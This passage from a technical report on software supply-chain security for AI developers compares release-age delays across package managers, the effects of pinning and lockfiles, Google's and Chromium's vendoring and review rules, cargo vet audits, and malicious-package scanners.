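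Other attacks relied entirely on floating tags. Earlier in March 2026, attackers moved many version tags of the action for Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, to malicious code. GitGuardian found 474 public repositories that ran it. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) describes a similar attack in June on 23 tags of an action called codfish/semantic-release-action. A release-age delay on packages would not have helped in either case, because the attackers published no new package version. Half a year before these attacks, some of the practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues brought together had begun to pin outside actions to commits and require approval for them.

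### How release-age delays work

A release-age delay, which many tools call a cooldown, applies when the installer chooses versions. The installer checks when each version reached the registry, ignores those that are too new, and takes the highest one left. Most of the tools in the table gained this feature after mid-2025. Nesbitt (2026) tracks the details in *Package managers need to cool down* and has found at least fourteen names for the setting.

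| Tool | Setting for seven days | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| npm | `min-release-age=7` | February 2026 |
| pnpm (alternative to npm) | `minimumReleaseAge: 10080` | September 2025; one day by default since version 11 |
| Yarn (alternative to npm) | `npmMinimalAgeGate: "7d"` | September 2025 |
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to=P7D` | January 2026 for fixed dates; version 26.1 for a rolling delay |
| uv | `exclude-newer = "7 days"` | December 2025 for a rolling delay |
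| Dependabot (GitHub's update bot) | `default-days: 7` | July 2025; now three days by default |

npm sets the delay before a new release can be installed in days, while pnpm sets it in minutes, so an engineer who copies the number 7 from npm's configuration to pnpm's gets a delay of seven minutes. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that pnpm's default one-day delay lets a newer release through if no older version fits the request, and becomes strict only when the user sets a value. Conda, a package manager that many scientists use, had no such setting by autumn 2026, though Mamba, a compatible alternative, had added one in August.

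A delay in the installer's settings usually does nothing when the installer works from a finished lockfile, because the lockfile already fixes the versions. That is fine if the delay applied when somebody wrote the lockfile. Companies with a mirror have a bigger problem, because pip's delay needs upload times from the index. Schneider warns that the option silently has no effect behind some mirrors, and advises users to test it before relying on it.

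A release's measured age can also be wrong. PyPI and npm record the upload time themselves, so an attacker with a stolen token can't backdate a release. But for GitHub Actions, Dependabot uses the date of the commit behind the tag, so code committed 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day delay.

For these reasons, an AI developer should enforce the delay on the mirror, using the upload times from the public registry. The delay then covers a researcher who runs `pip install` in a scratch folder and a container build that nobody configured, both of which a setting in each project would miss.

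### How long to wait

If a malicious release stays available for a time T, a delay of D keeps it out when T is shorter than D. If T is longer, machines can still install it for the remaining T − D. The table applies this to several attacks. The times for LiteLLM and Telnyx come from PyPI's report, as relayed by lilMONSTER, and those for Nx and durabletask come from Schneider.

| Malicious release | Time available | Exposure left by a 1-day delay | 3-day delay | 7-day delay |
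|---|---|---|---|---|
| durabletask, a Microsoft package (May 2026) | about 2 hours | none | none | none |
| LiteLLM (March 2026) | 2 h 32 min | none | none | none |
| Axios (March 2026) | about 3 hours | none | none | none |
| Telnyx (March 2026) | 3 h 42 min | none | none | none |
| Nx, a build tool (August 2025) | at most 5 h 12 min | none | none | none |
| Longest known time in Santos-Grueiro's sample | 2.5 days | 1.5 days | none | none |
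| torchtriton (December 2022) | about 5 days | 4 days | 2 days | none |

Larger samples show a similar pattern. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. Their 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the releases, and a seven-day delay 40. A three-day delay would also have kept out 40, since none of those stayed online for more than 2.5 days. The removal time of the other release is unknown. The programmer William Woodruff, whose November 2025 blog post popularized such delays, looked at ten attacks and found that eight had an attack window of less than a week.

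These attacks all come from public write-ups, which may over-represent the ones that people caught quickly. Santos-Grueiro's wider count of 4,229 malicious npm versions is less reassuring. Public advisories named 76% of them in less than a day, 83% in less than seven days and 90% in less than 30 days. The registry has often removed a package before the advisory appears, so removal was probably faster than these figures suggest. Still, it would be rash to tell a research team that a week's delay stops nearly all attacks.

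Seven days has become the usual delay, but not necessarily because people did this calculation. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot. In the ten months after the cooldown feature appeared, 135 of them adopted a delay. Among adopters who kept the feature, 64.3% of the package types with a general delay had it set to seven days. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from a security checker. One such checker, zizmor, warns by default about any delay under seven days, so many projects may have chosen seven just to clear the warning.

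How much a delay matters depends on how often a package is released. With a package released as often as vLLM, a seven-day delay would usually leave a team at least one release behind, and the missing release may be the one that supports a model the team wants to try. A one-day delay would hardly affect the team and would have stopped most of the attacks above. For an AI developer, one to three days for research and seven for production software seems a reasonable starting point. Nightly builds don't work with any of these delays, so a team that needs them has to exempt the package and should run it where it can do little harm.

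### Objections to waiting

Paterson (2026) objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that delays work only because other people install the release first and get hacked. If everybody waited a week, nobody would notice the malware until the week was over. Woodruff replied that those who wait are relying mainly on security companies, which scan new releases and have a financial reason to find malware quickly. Woodruff also thinks it unrealistic to expect everyone to wait, as Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*.

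The record partly supports both. Scanners can examine a package without installing it on anything valuable, so a delay can work without anyone being compromised first. But in April 2026, when attackers poisoned xinference, a Python package for serving models, the maintainers withdrew the releases within hours of the first report from a user.

Paterson would prefer the registries themselves to hold back each new release for a few days, as the Linux distribution Debian does. During that time, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the registry could notify the maintainers, who would spot a release they had not made. This would also protect people who never configure anything. But a programmer who maintains several small libraries, each depending on the last, would have to wait at every step to use their own fix. PyPI had announced no such plan by April 2026. An AI developer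 can build a private version by having its mirror hold new releases and scan them during the wait, and it can avoid free-riding by reporting what it finds.

Delays help less against malware that stays quiet. The xz backdoor sat in published releases for about a month, so a delay of three or seven days would have made no difference. An attacker who knows that most companies wait a week can also write code that does nothing for its first ten days. Scanners that read the code may still find it, but those that wait for suspicious behavior won't. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) grants that delays are easy but doubts that they are a real solution to malicious dependencies. That doubt is justified for patient attackers, but a delay takes little effort and protects against the quick credential thefts that made up most of the attacks in 2025 and 2026.

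### Does pinning reduce risk?

A study by He and colleagues tested whether pinning makes a project safer, using 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories. For each project, they reconstructed all the dependencies that npm would have installed at five dates over about a year. They then repeated this with every direct dependency pinned and compared the two sets.

Pinning barely reduced projects' exposure to attackers. It lowered the average number of links in a project's dependency graph that accepted new versions automatically from 432 to 428. A typical repository in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, and pinning the direct dependencies doesn't control the versions of the transitive ones. Meanwhile, the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.13 to 2.70, and the average number of outdated direct dependencies rose from 5.96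 to 8.78.

In large projects, pinning even increased the number of floating links. In the statistical model that He and colleagues fitted, pinning multiplies that number by roughly e^(−0.519 + 0.084 ln n), where n is the number of dependencies. This is a cut of about 28% for a project with 10 dependencies and 12% for one with 100. The effect disappears at 498 dependencies, and at 2,000 pinning adds about 13%. The increase occurs because npm installs two copies of a library if one package requires version 1.2.0 and another requires a newer version, and each copy may bring in further dependencies that float.

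Despite its title, *Pinning Is Futile* studies only the pinning of direct dependencies. It recommends that applications freeze their whole set of dependencies with a lockfile, which 44% of the repositories did. It also assumes that nobody updates a pinned package during the year studied, so it measures the harm from pinning packages and then neglecting them. Python installers allow only one version of a package in an environment. He and colleagues expect that in such systems, pinning direct dependencies would still do little good, but would cause more version conflicts rather than more floating links.

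### Getting security fixes into a locked project

Lockfiles and update delays hold back security fixes along with every other change. The pressure to patch quickly has also grown. One commenter under Brockmeier's article pointed out that an attacker can now ask a language model to compare the old and new versions, identify the flaw that was fixed and write an exploit to use against everyone who hasn't updated. Another replied that most reported flaws don't matter in a given setup. Both are right, because the urgency depends on the system. A flaw in the web framework of a public model service may need a fix the same day, while the same flaw on a cluster node that accepts no outside connections can often wait for the next regular update.

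Several tools therefore exempt security fixes. Dependabot doesn't delay updates that fix a known vulnerability, and it also switches off pnpm's and Yarn's own delays for them. Hex, Elixir's package manager, lifts the delay for a package when the locked version has a security advisory. Schneider found that broad rules in Renovate, another update bot, can delay security updates unless the team explicitly exempts them.

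An attacker might try to exploit the exemption by presenting malware as an urgent fix. This would not be easy, because getting an advisory published takes more work than stealing a token and draws the attention of the people an attacker wants to avoid. A company can reduce the risk by having a person confirm each exemption and by exempting one exact version instead of a whole package.

Axios shows why the exact version matters when exempting a package from a security rule. pnpm has an optional rule that blocks a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than for an earlier release. The rule blocked Axios 0.30.3, which was genuine. Users who responded by exempting every version of Axios would also have let in 0.30.4, which came from the attacker. Santos-Grueiro found 290 public repositories that exempt whole packages from this rule.

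The same rule also blocks some genuine fixes. In July 2023 a maintainer of semver, a small npm package with about a billion downloads a week, published a security fix for an older release line by hand. pnpm refuses that version, 6.3.1, as a "possible package takeover". This refusal caused 14 of the 16 failed installations in Santos-Grueiro's test of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, and 994 repositories have an exemption for the version. People who see many such false alarms will get used to adding exemptions without checking.

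The practitioners at the September 2025 meeting named breaking changes, weak tests and pressure to ship as the main obstacles to keeping dependencies up to date. All of these apply to research code, where a new version of PyTorch may change a result without raising an error. In one workable arrangement, a small team maintains a shared base environment of PyTorch, the CUDA packages and other common libraries, which it locks by hash, tests on real GPUs and updates every week or two. Researchers add what they need on top, subject to the mirror's delay, and save a lockfile with each experiment so that others can rerun it.

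Schneider suggests assessing a critical vulnerability within 24 hours and patching it within 72. Lockfiles help because a security team can search them for the affected version and know within minutes which projects to update. Without lockfiles, the team would have to inspect each machine to find out which version it has.

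## Keeping copies of third-party source in the company repository

A lockfile can hold a project to exact files, but those files still come from outside the company, which may never have looked at the source behind them. Vendoring copies that source into the company's repository, so an update becomes an ordinary code change that someone must propose, colleagues can review, and anyone can later undo. According to *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), Russ Cox of Google argued in 2019 that vendoring is a principled way to control supply-chain risk if a company regards each dependency as a liability.

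Google keeps outside code in a directory called third_party within google3, its main shared repository, and publishes detailed rules for it. Everything that Google doesn't wholly own belongs there, including precompiled libraries, data, snippets from Stack Overflow and a library that an employee wrote for a PhD thesis. The rules bar outside code from the repository's area for experiments, so a researcher can't put a downloaded project there for a quick test. Android, Chromium, Waymo and code outside google3 have separate policies, and no published source shows how much of Google's AI research the google3 rules cover.

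### From download to use

Suppose a Google engineer wants to use fastgrid, the made-up package from the lockfile example, and fastgrid's repository contains a copy of gridparse. Google's *Adding Code to //third_party* estimates that importing a package takes a few hours of work, plus about a day's wait for a review.

The engineer first searches third_party, because a colleague may have imported fastgrid already. If nobody has, the engineer downloads the source, preferably from GitHub rather than PyPI, according to Google's Python rules. Google's *Get the Code* requires the first change to contain the files exactly as they arrived, even if they don't build yet. Edits for Google's systems follow in later changes, so anyone can see what Google altered and undo it. Engineers who use Copybara, a Google tool that re-applies stored edits at every import, may include those edits in the first change.

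The copy of gridparse bundled with fastgrid has to be removed. Google's *Put the Code in (the Right) //third_party* forbids packages nested inside other packages because they lead to duplicates, missed license terms and unnoticed vulnerabilities. Suppose the bundled copy is version 0.4.2, which has a known flaw, and third_party already holds the repaired 0.5.0. If 0.4.2 stayed inside fastgrid, a security engineer who looked up gridparse would find only the repaired version. The engineer importing fastgrid therefore deletes the bundled copy and makes fastgrid use 0.5.0, a combination that fastgrid's developers may never have tested. If third_party had no gridparse, the engineer would have to import it separately, with its own directory and review.

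The result looks like this:

```
third_party/py/
  fastgrid/
    BUILD
    LICENSE
    METADATA
    OWNERS
    __init__.py
    ...
  gridparse/
    ...
```

Google's *Document the Code and its Context* sets out what the four files in capitals must contain. LICENSE holds the full text of the license, since a name or a link isn't enough. OWNERS begins with two full-time employees. BUILD gives the type of license and the build instructions, and can limit which teams may use the package. METADATA records where the code came from:

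```
name: "fastgrid"
third_party {
  url { type: GIT  value: "(address of fastgrid's repository)" }
  version: "v2.1.0"
  last_upgrade_date { year: 2026  month: 11  day: 3 }
}
```

The date is the day Google last copied a version from upstream, meaning the original project, not the day the project's authors released that version. Google's *Third Party METADATA* tells engineers not to change the date when they make local edits. Changing it after a small edit would make an old copy look recent. If fastgrid's authors fix a flaw on 20 November, the security team can tell from the entry above that Google's copy doesn't have the fix, unless somebody patched it by hand.

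For Python packages, the engineer also deletes setup.py, Makefiles, configure scripts and similar files, and writes new rules for Google's build system. Google says it does this because unused files confuse people. Deleting build scripts also improves security, because the xz attacker used them, but harmful code in the library's ordinary files would still get through.

### Who looks after the copy

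Google expects the two owners to maintain the library for the whole company. Under *//third_party Owners' and Users' Responsibilities*, they should watch for security announcements, patch vulnerabilities promptly and upgrade before the upstream project stops supporting their version. They also have to help with an upgrade that another team needs, even if their own team gains nothing from it. Owners who want to stop must find a successor or, if they can't, delete the library.

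By default, a package's owner should be able to submit a working upgrade with 30 days' notice, and teams that use the package have to adapt their code in that time or get an exception. Those teams also need tests that fail visibly when an upgrade breaks their project. If a project breaks without failing a test, Google is unlikely to reverse the upgrade.

When a package has no owner, Google's compliance team may contact the teams whose code depends on it. Those teams can adopt the package, switch to an alternative, delete the code that uses it, or let that code break when the package is removed. For most rule violations, Google allows two months to fix the problem or get an exception.

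Google engineers have described how this system fails. Their 2020 book on software engineering, in a chapter that Abseil (a Google library project) hosts online, gives the example of Alice, who imports a package to finish a demo before a vacation, and Bob, who agrees to be the other owner. Neither knows how the package works, and neither notices when somebody later uses it deep inside Google Search. Years afterwards, when a vulnerability forces an upgrade, Bob has become a manager and Alice has changed teams, but the OWNERS file still lists both. Google can't just delete the package, because thousands of projects depend on it. The book acknowledges that the third_party policies don't work for such cases, which it calls common. The threat of deletion is realistic only for packages with few users, but absent owners do the most harm in packages that systems like Search depend on.

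### The One Version Rule

Google's *The One Version Rule* allows only one version of a package in third_party. A fork, meaning a modified copy developed separately, counts as another version even under a different name. Each extra copy needs its own updates. Upstream developers focus their security work mostly on the latest release, so an older copy may have flaws that nobody has reported for that version.

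The rule also prevents diamond dependencies, in which a program depends on two versions of the same package by different routes. In Google's example, project A uses version 1 of a library called Foo through another library. A also uses project C, which at first doesn't use Foo.

```
Before:   A → ... → Foo v1
          A → C

After:    A → ... → Foo v1
          A → C → Foo v2
```

Somebody adds Foo v2 to third_party and makes it the default. C's developers then start using Foo and choose the default version. Project A now depends on both versions and breaks, although its developers changed nothing and C's developers followed the rules. A C++ build fails when the linker tries to combine the two versions, while a Java program builds with both and may run either. Google estimates that untangling such a conflict takes days or weeks.

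When a build fails, developers at least know that something is wrong. Tweag's *Managing dependency graph* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the program works with either version most of the time and fails only under heavy load. Some languages let developers rename one version so that a program can include both. But as Abseil points out, renaming doesn't help when the program creates an object with version 1 and passes it to code that expects version 2.

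Because only one version is allowed, anyone who wants to upgrade to Foo v2 also has to deal with A's use of v1. Google allows both versions during the upgrade, on terms that depend on how long it takes.

| Length of exception | What the team must do | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Under a month | File a request that explains the migration | Always given; with the standard directory format, work can start at once |
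| Over a month | Write a plan to move everyone and remove the duplicate, with time and staffing estimates, and get a director's signature | Required before the team proceeds; plans usually run to one quarter for software and two for hardware |
| Permanent | File a request | Rare |

Google used to allow directories named after versions, but found that people took this as permission to keep several versions. It now bans such directories except for Java, Haskell and other approved cases.

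The rule moves work from the person who would have hit the conflict to everyone who uses the package, and some of them resent it. In Halfspace's *Monorepos and Forced Migrations* (2021), a Google engineer describes how a colleague in Europe changed a dependency and broke the engineer's systems. By the time the alerts arrived, the European team had gone home. Restoring the old interface needed special permission, and the engineer was uncomfortable rolling back the release because it contained an unrelated critical fix. The engineer spent most of a workday looking for somebody who could approve a solution, and reports such episodes at least twice a month. This is one person's experience, and it isn't only about outside code. But the engineer also fairly complains that Google's book praises the rule without weighing its drawbacks against the alternatives.

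### Fuchsia and Chromium

Two other Google projects vendor their dependencies under looser rules. One is Fuchsia, an operating system, which has a one-version policy for source code but exempts prebuilt packages. Fuchsia's *External dependencies* distinguishes tracking upstream, where developers regularly merge new versions with their local edits, from forking, where the project takes control of the code and renames it. This distinction helps an assessor, because a team tracking upstream should be able to show recent merges. According to Fuchsia's *Third-party source code management*, each dependency should have two named owners, as in google3.

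Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, usually refers to an exact revision of a third-party Git repository instead of copying in its files. According to Chromium's instructions, its developers mirror that repository on Google's servers so that they can still build if the original goes down. Chromium's *Adding third_party Libraries* allows a dependency nested inside another project if the outer project can build on its own and nothing else in Chromium needs the inner one.

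Chromium also goes furthest in automating updates. A service updates each dependency by default, and a team that wants to update by hand, or never, needs an approved exception. Teams can't get an exception just because only tests use the library. Automatic updates bring in security fixes quickly, but they also leave less time for others to discover a malicious change before the company adopts it. An AI developer that copies this arrangement should apply its release-age delay to the update service too.

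### Benefits and costs

A vendored copy stays available when a registry fails or an author deletes a project, though a mirror provides that too. Keeping the source under the company's own version control has further benefits. An employee has to import each new release, so the malicious Axios version would have got in only if someone had imported it during the roughly three hours it was online. Engineers can compare the new code with the old line by line. When a vulnerability becomes public, they can fix the company's copy without waiting for upstream, and every program gets the fix at its next build.

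Maintaining vendored code takes continuous work. *Reproducibility in Disguise* (2024) concludes that vendoring every dependency has proved too onerous for most organizations, partly because few developers realize how much code their transitive dependencies contain. Tools make importing easier. Google's Puppy converts a GitHub project to the third_party layout, and a Meta tool described in Fitzhardinge's *Reindeer* imports Rust packages into a shared repository and writes their build rules. Someone still has to decide whether an update is safe and fix whatever it breaks.

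Meta has a very large shared repository that its *Why Buck2* describes as functionally similar to Google's. Kadluczka reports in *What it is like to work in Meta's (Facebook's) monorepo* that each package there has one version at any given commit. Local edits to third-party code make each update harder. Over several years, Meta's engineers modified their copy of WebRTC, an open-source library for audio and video calls, until merging new upstream versions took too much work. Meta's *Escaping the Fork* (2026) describes how they solved this problem.

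The engineers couldn't replace their old fork of the library in one step, because a fault might have affected billions of users on many kinds of device. They put the fork and the new version in the same app and switched users between them to compare. To do this in C++, they had to rename thousands of conflicting symbols and write more than 10,000 lines of code to direct each call to the right version. In total, they changed hundreds of thousands of lines and moved more than 50 uses of the library to the new version. The fork had contained vulnerabilities and deprecated libraries that the new version removed.

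Meta now keeps each local edit on its own branch in a separate Git repository, with a stated purpose and an owning team, and merges these branches into every new upstream release. It is also training AI agents to resolve most of the merge conflicts. This could make vendoring practical for more companies. Two versions of a library can also coexist in one program, as WebRTC shows, but few research teams would be willing to do the work this takes.

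Copies that nobody tracks do worse. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) cites a study by Ramkisoen and colleagues in which fixes took a median of 27 weeks to reach copied files. It also cites Wyss and colleagues, who found 6,292 npm packages that embed another package without declaring it. Of these, 207 had vulnerabilities that npm's audit command couldn't detect. Neither study measured companies with owners and METADATA files, so the figures better reflect what happens without such records than what happens at Google. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) found a similar problem in forks of open-source projects, where many vulnerabilities would be easy to fix but the forks don't have enough people to fix them.

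### Two research teams and one tensor library

In a hypothetical example, an AI developer has one shared repository with one version of tensorlib, a library that handles large arrays of numbers on GPUs. An evaluation team is comparing twenty models on tensorlib 3 and has six weeks of work left. A training team needs tensorlib 4 because version 3 doesn't support the GPUs that have just arrived. Version 4 also adds numbers in a different order, which slightly shifts some evaluation scores. Both teams use an internal library, metrics, that calls tensorlib.

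Under rules like Google's, the training team announces the upgrade with 30 days' notice. The evaluation team's programs still work with version 4, so ordinary tests pass. But if the evaluation team switches in the middle of its comparison, it can't tell whether a small difference between two models comes from the models or from the library. It can rerun the earlier evaluations, which uses GPU time, or ask to keep version 3 for six weeks. Keeping it for more than a month requires a written plan and a director's signature.

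If the company grants the exception, each team can build its own programs with its own version. The rules_python guide *How to use a common set of dependencies with multiple PyPI versions* covers this situation for Bazel, the public version of Google's build system. In its example, two programs take their packages from different requirements files while sharing internal libraries. The people who maintain the metrics library must keep it working with both versions and test every change twice.

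Training and evaluation code that need different versions of a package can't safely run in the same process. Python has one global set of package names, so `import tensorlib` can't mean version 3 in one file and version 4 in another. Fuchsia's copy of Bazel's Python rules contains a warning that if a build includes two versions of a PyPI package, only one will end up in the program, with no guarantee which. The program may then start normally and run the evaluation code with a version its developers never tested. Aspect, a build-tools vendor that has seen about 80 separate requirements files at one finance company, says that such mixtures often work, but that failures take a long time to diagnose. It is safer to run training and evaluation as separate programs and pass the model between them as a file in a format that both versions can read.

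The evaluation team could also stay on an old commit. A commit in a repository like Meta's pins the version of every package, like a lockfile for the whole company, so the team can finish its comparison without an exception. The team would miss six weeks of everybody else's fixes, including security patches, but that is tolerable for an isolated cluster job.

Importing new packages is a bigger obstacle for research than upgrading old ones. If a company already had 40 of vLLM's 69 direct dependencies, and each of the other 29 took three hours to import, the work would take 87 hours, or more than two working weeks, not counting transitive dependencies. A researcher who only wants to check whether vLLM suits a new model will not wait that long.

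Abseil's chapter sensibly distinguishes code that only has to work today, for which it calls any handy dependencies reasonable, from code that people will maintain over time. However, it assumes that the downloads aren't malicious, which an AI developer can't do. So short experiments still need a mirror, a lockfile and a place to run where a bad package can do little damage. Vendoring makes more sense for shared libraries, production services and anything that handles signing keys or model weights. A company also has to start managing experimental code as long-term code once other teams begin to rely on it, a step that Alice and Bob missed.

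### Compiled GPU packages

The packages that matter most to AI developers are among the hardest to vendor properly. PyTorch has its own third_party folder. Android's copy of that folder has dozens of entries, including vendored libraries such as XNNPACK (fast neural-network routines for CPUs) and build files for NVIDIA's CUDA and its neural-network library, cuDNN. Under Google's rule against nesting, an engineer would have to take out each bundled library, import it separately and make PyTorch build with the versions the rest of the company uses.

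Many teams store the prebuilt wheel instead of the source, which avoids a long build and the work of matching compilers, CUDA versions and GPU models. They have to use binaries for some components, such as cuDNN, which NVIDIA distributes only in compiled form.

A binary stored in the repository stays available, but most of the other benefits of storing source are lost. If someone replaces a PyTorch wheel, a colleague can see that the file changed but not what changed. Chromium strongly discourages binaries because a reviewer "has no way to determine the legitimacy" of such a change. The company also can't repair a flaw in the file. In practice, a wheel in the repository gives little more protection than the same wheel on a mirror with its hash in a lockfile.

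Google discourages binaries just as strongly, partly because they break often, and expects any team that must use one to be able to recompile it on demand. A practical compromise for PyTorch is to compile the shared wheel from vendored source and store it with a record of the exact source and build settings. The security team can then read the source, patch it and rebuild. For cuDNN, the company can only pin the file's hash, limit who may replace it, and accept relying on NVIDIA.

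### Signs that a vendored tree is decaying

Most of the early signs are visible in the files that record each package's origin and owners, so a program can look for them every week:

- OWNERS lists people who have left the company or moved to other work. A staff directory is enough to find them, though it is also worth asking those who remain when they last upgraded the package.
- The version in METADATA is one that upstream no longer supports, or `last_upgrade_date` is recent but the version hasn't changed in years.
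- Temporary exceptions have passed their expiry dates and both versions are still there.
- The number of packages that nobody can update automatically is growing. Chromium makes this easy to count, because its developers must label a copy that has diverged too far as `Static.HardFork`.
- The copy differs from the upstream version it is supposed to match, and no stored patch explains the difference. Usually somebody made a direct edit and forgot it, but it could also be tampering.
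- Libraries turn up inside other packages, or in project folders outside third_party. A search for files with identical contents will find exact copies, but not edited ones.

Binaries need a practical test, in which an assessor picks a few stored wheels that the company is supposed to be able to rebuild and asks their owners to rebuild them from the recorded source. To test upgrades, the assessor can choose a package that many teams use, such as the tensor library, and measure how long it takes to move all those teams to the current release. That time is a fair estimate of how long an urgent security fix would take if it were available only in that release.

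## Reviewing third-party code before it is used

Once a package's source is in the company's repository, someone can read it before anyone runs it. Often nobody does, even where every new package needs a review, because a review can mean checking the license, judging whether the package is worth having, assessing what an attacker could do through it, or reading the code for harmful behavior. The table compares Google's published rules for its main repository with Chromium's.

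| Kind of review | Google's main repository | Chromium |
|---|---|---|
| License check | Required for new packages and changed licenses | Required for the same |
| Fitness check (is the package worth its size and upkeep?) | No separate step | Required before the import begins |
| Security assessment | The security team follows up on new packages, usually without holding them back | Required, though Rust packages go through their own review |
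| Line-by-line audit | No general requirement | A light version, for Rust packages |

### Google's mandatory check

Google tells its engineers that a new package in google3 needs approval from a third-party reviewer, the package's other owner and, for some programming languages, a language specialist. Google's *Third-Party Reviewers* gives the third-party reviewer a checklist. For fastgrid, the made-up package from the import example, the reviewer would confirm that it is in the right directory, that its license is allowed and that METADATA gives its source and version. The checklist also covers the rules on owners and duplicate versions, and the reviewer can complete all of these checks without knowing what fastgrid's code does.

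This review is needed only when someone adds a new package or changes a LICENSE, OWNERS, METADATA or PATENTS file. A reviewer may get about a dozen such changes a week and should respond within two business days. Most reviews should take a few minutes. Unknown, prohibited or oddly worded licenses go to specialists, as do packages with more than ten licenses or over 1,000 lines of license text. The specialists generally need another one or two business days.

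Google's security team separately monitors new packages with a tracker, and an automated system sends their owners requests for any information the team needs. Engineers are supposed to contact the team if a package could process users' content or carries some other security risk. They explain what the package does, what data it will handle and where it will run. The team may then ask for a security note in METADATA, a safer interface, or limits on who can build with the package. Google says this review is asynchronous and unlikely to delay a launch.

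Reviewing code after importing it works better for accidental flaws than for malicious code. A flaw in an image parser does no damage until an attacker finds it and can reach it, so a review two weeks after the import may still be in time. That would be too late for a credential stealer, which does its damage the first time somebody runs it.

### Chromium's approvals

According to Chromium, an engineer who wants to import a third-party library first writes to the project's Technical Steering Council to explain what the library is for and which alternatives the team considered. The council also asks about security, including whether the library uses a memory-safe language and whether it processes untrusted input. It asks how well the library's developers maintain it and how much it adds to build times and download size. If the library will enlarge the Android app by more than 16 kB, the engineer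 should look for ways to reduce the increase.

The engineer then needs approval from the security team, from a reviewer who checks the license and maintenance plans, and from an owner of the third_party directory. Known risks go into the package's README, where other teams can find them before they use the library. The README must also label the package security-critical if the package ships in the product and, for example, parses complex file formats or accepts untrusted data from the internet.

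An AI developer could use most of these questions unchanged, but it should widen the definition of security-critical. Chromium's definition covers only code that ships in the product, but a library that loads model files from strangers is risky even if only researchers run it.

### Shared audits of Rust packages

Mozilla's tool cargo vet records who has audited which packages, called crates, in the Rust programming language. According to Mozilla's *Cargo Vet*, people don't ordinarily audit open-source dependencies because it is too much work. The tool reduces the work by letting projects share their audits.

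An auditor certifies a crate to one of two standards, which Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines:

- "Safe-to-run" means that people can compile, run and test the crate on a workstation without surprises, such as reading unrelated files, installing software, contacting untrusted servers or mining cryptocurrency.
- "Safe-to-deploy" also means that the crate won't introduce a serious vulnerability into production software that handles untrusted input.

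Under the stricter standard, "safe to deploy", auditors must understand a crate's "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer takes over some of Rust's usual memory checks, and its use of powerful functions such as file access. They don't have to check all of its logic. By default, according to Mozilla's *Specifying Policies*, crates that end up in the finished program or help build it must be safe to deploy, while crates used only during development must be safe to run.

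Audits can build on one another. If one auditor has audited version 1.2.3 of a crate and another has audited the changes between 1.2.3 and 1.2.4, cargo vet accepts 1.2.4. Auditors can also record that a crate failed an audit. At Fuchsia, such a record overrides any exemption the crate had.

To use another company's audits, an engineer adds the address of its audit file to the project's settings. cargo vet then downloads the file and treats the entries like the project's own. Mozilla's *Importing Audits* explains that a company that imports Google's audits doesn't also get the audits Google imports from others. Google's *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023) says the company shared its audits to reduce duplicated effort, since several of its open-source projects had been auditing the same crates. Projects outside Google also use these audits. Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly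 code, already imported the Fuchsia and Chromium audits when a December 2024 post on its issue tracker proposed switching to Google's combined ones (tschneidereit, 2024).

An imported audit is only as reliable as the original review, which may have been quick. According to ChromeOS's *cargo-vet*, someone mildly familiar with Rust should take under five minutes to skim 1,000 lines, looking for obviously malicious code and sending any home-made cryptography to a specialist. At five minutes per 1,000 lines, a million-line library would take about 83 hours. ChromeOS doesn't automatically accept outside audits, because Google's security rules require a Google employee to review imported crates.

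Chromium used to require cargo vet audits for most crates. Chromium's *Rust third-party code* now calls the supporting files "somewhat obsolete", though Chromium keeps the old audits so that others can import them. A company that relies on Chromium's audits therefore shouldn't expect many new ones. In its current checklist, Chromium asks reviewers to look at every unsafe block, for no more than a minute or two each, and to check any code that runs during the build. They can skip tests and look less closely at crates by authors Chromium already trusts, such as Rust's maintainers.

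AI developers would benefit more from copying cargo vet's approach than from using the tool itself, because it is built for Rust packages and most research code depends on Python packages with large amounts of compiled C++ and GPU code. A shared record of who read which version of a package, and to what standard, would save AI developers from repeating each other's reviews.

### Anthropic's move from manual to automated approval

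Anthropic used to review dependencies by hand, according to an undated case study by Socket, a company that sells package scanning. In it, Anthropic engineer Ziyad Edher recalled spending 15 minutes on each dependency and reviewing 5 to 10 a day, which comes to 6.25 to 12.5 hours in a five-day week. At that rate, a single pass through vLLM's 69 direct dependencies would take more than 17 hours.

At ChromeOS's skimming speed, a reviewer can cover roughly 3,000 lines in fifteen minutes, so for a large library the reviewer was probably judging its reputation and a few risky files more than the code as a whole.

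Anthropic's developers now request packages through an internal tool, which gets scores from Socket. Packages whose scores meet preset thresholds are approved automatically, and a person reviews the rest. This is close to what a curated store for research needs, because most requests no longer wait for a person. Edher thought Socket was probably also much better at judging a dependency than an engineer tired from reviewing several others that day.

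The case study's headline figure of 95% refers to both the share of reviews that Socket automated and the cut in time spent on manual reviews. The two would be equal only if the remaining packages were no harder to review than the rest, and they are probably the hardest. If the time really fell by 95%, 19 to 38 minutes of manual work a week would remain. The study also reports savings of over five hours a week, which fits the low end of Edher's estimate. It gives no count of the malicious packages that Socket caught or missed, so it provides decent evidence about workload but almost none about safety.

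### What scanners look for

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, compared 11 research and open-source tools, which work in four ways:

- Rule-based scanners search the code and the package's description for suspicious patterns. The better ones follow data through the program, for instance from a password file to a network request.
- Sandboxes run the package and record what it does.
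- Machine-learning classifiers compare features such as the structure of the code or the order of its function calls with those of known malware.
- AI reviewers have a language model read the code and judge its purpose.

All of them have the same difficulty, which is that malware and legitimate software call the same functions. A build script and a backdoor can both use the standard JavaScript function for starting another program, and the call alone is not enough to tell them apart.

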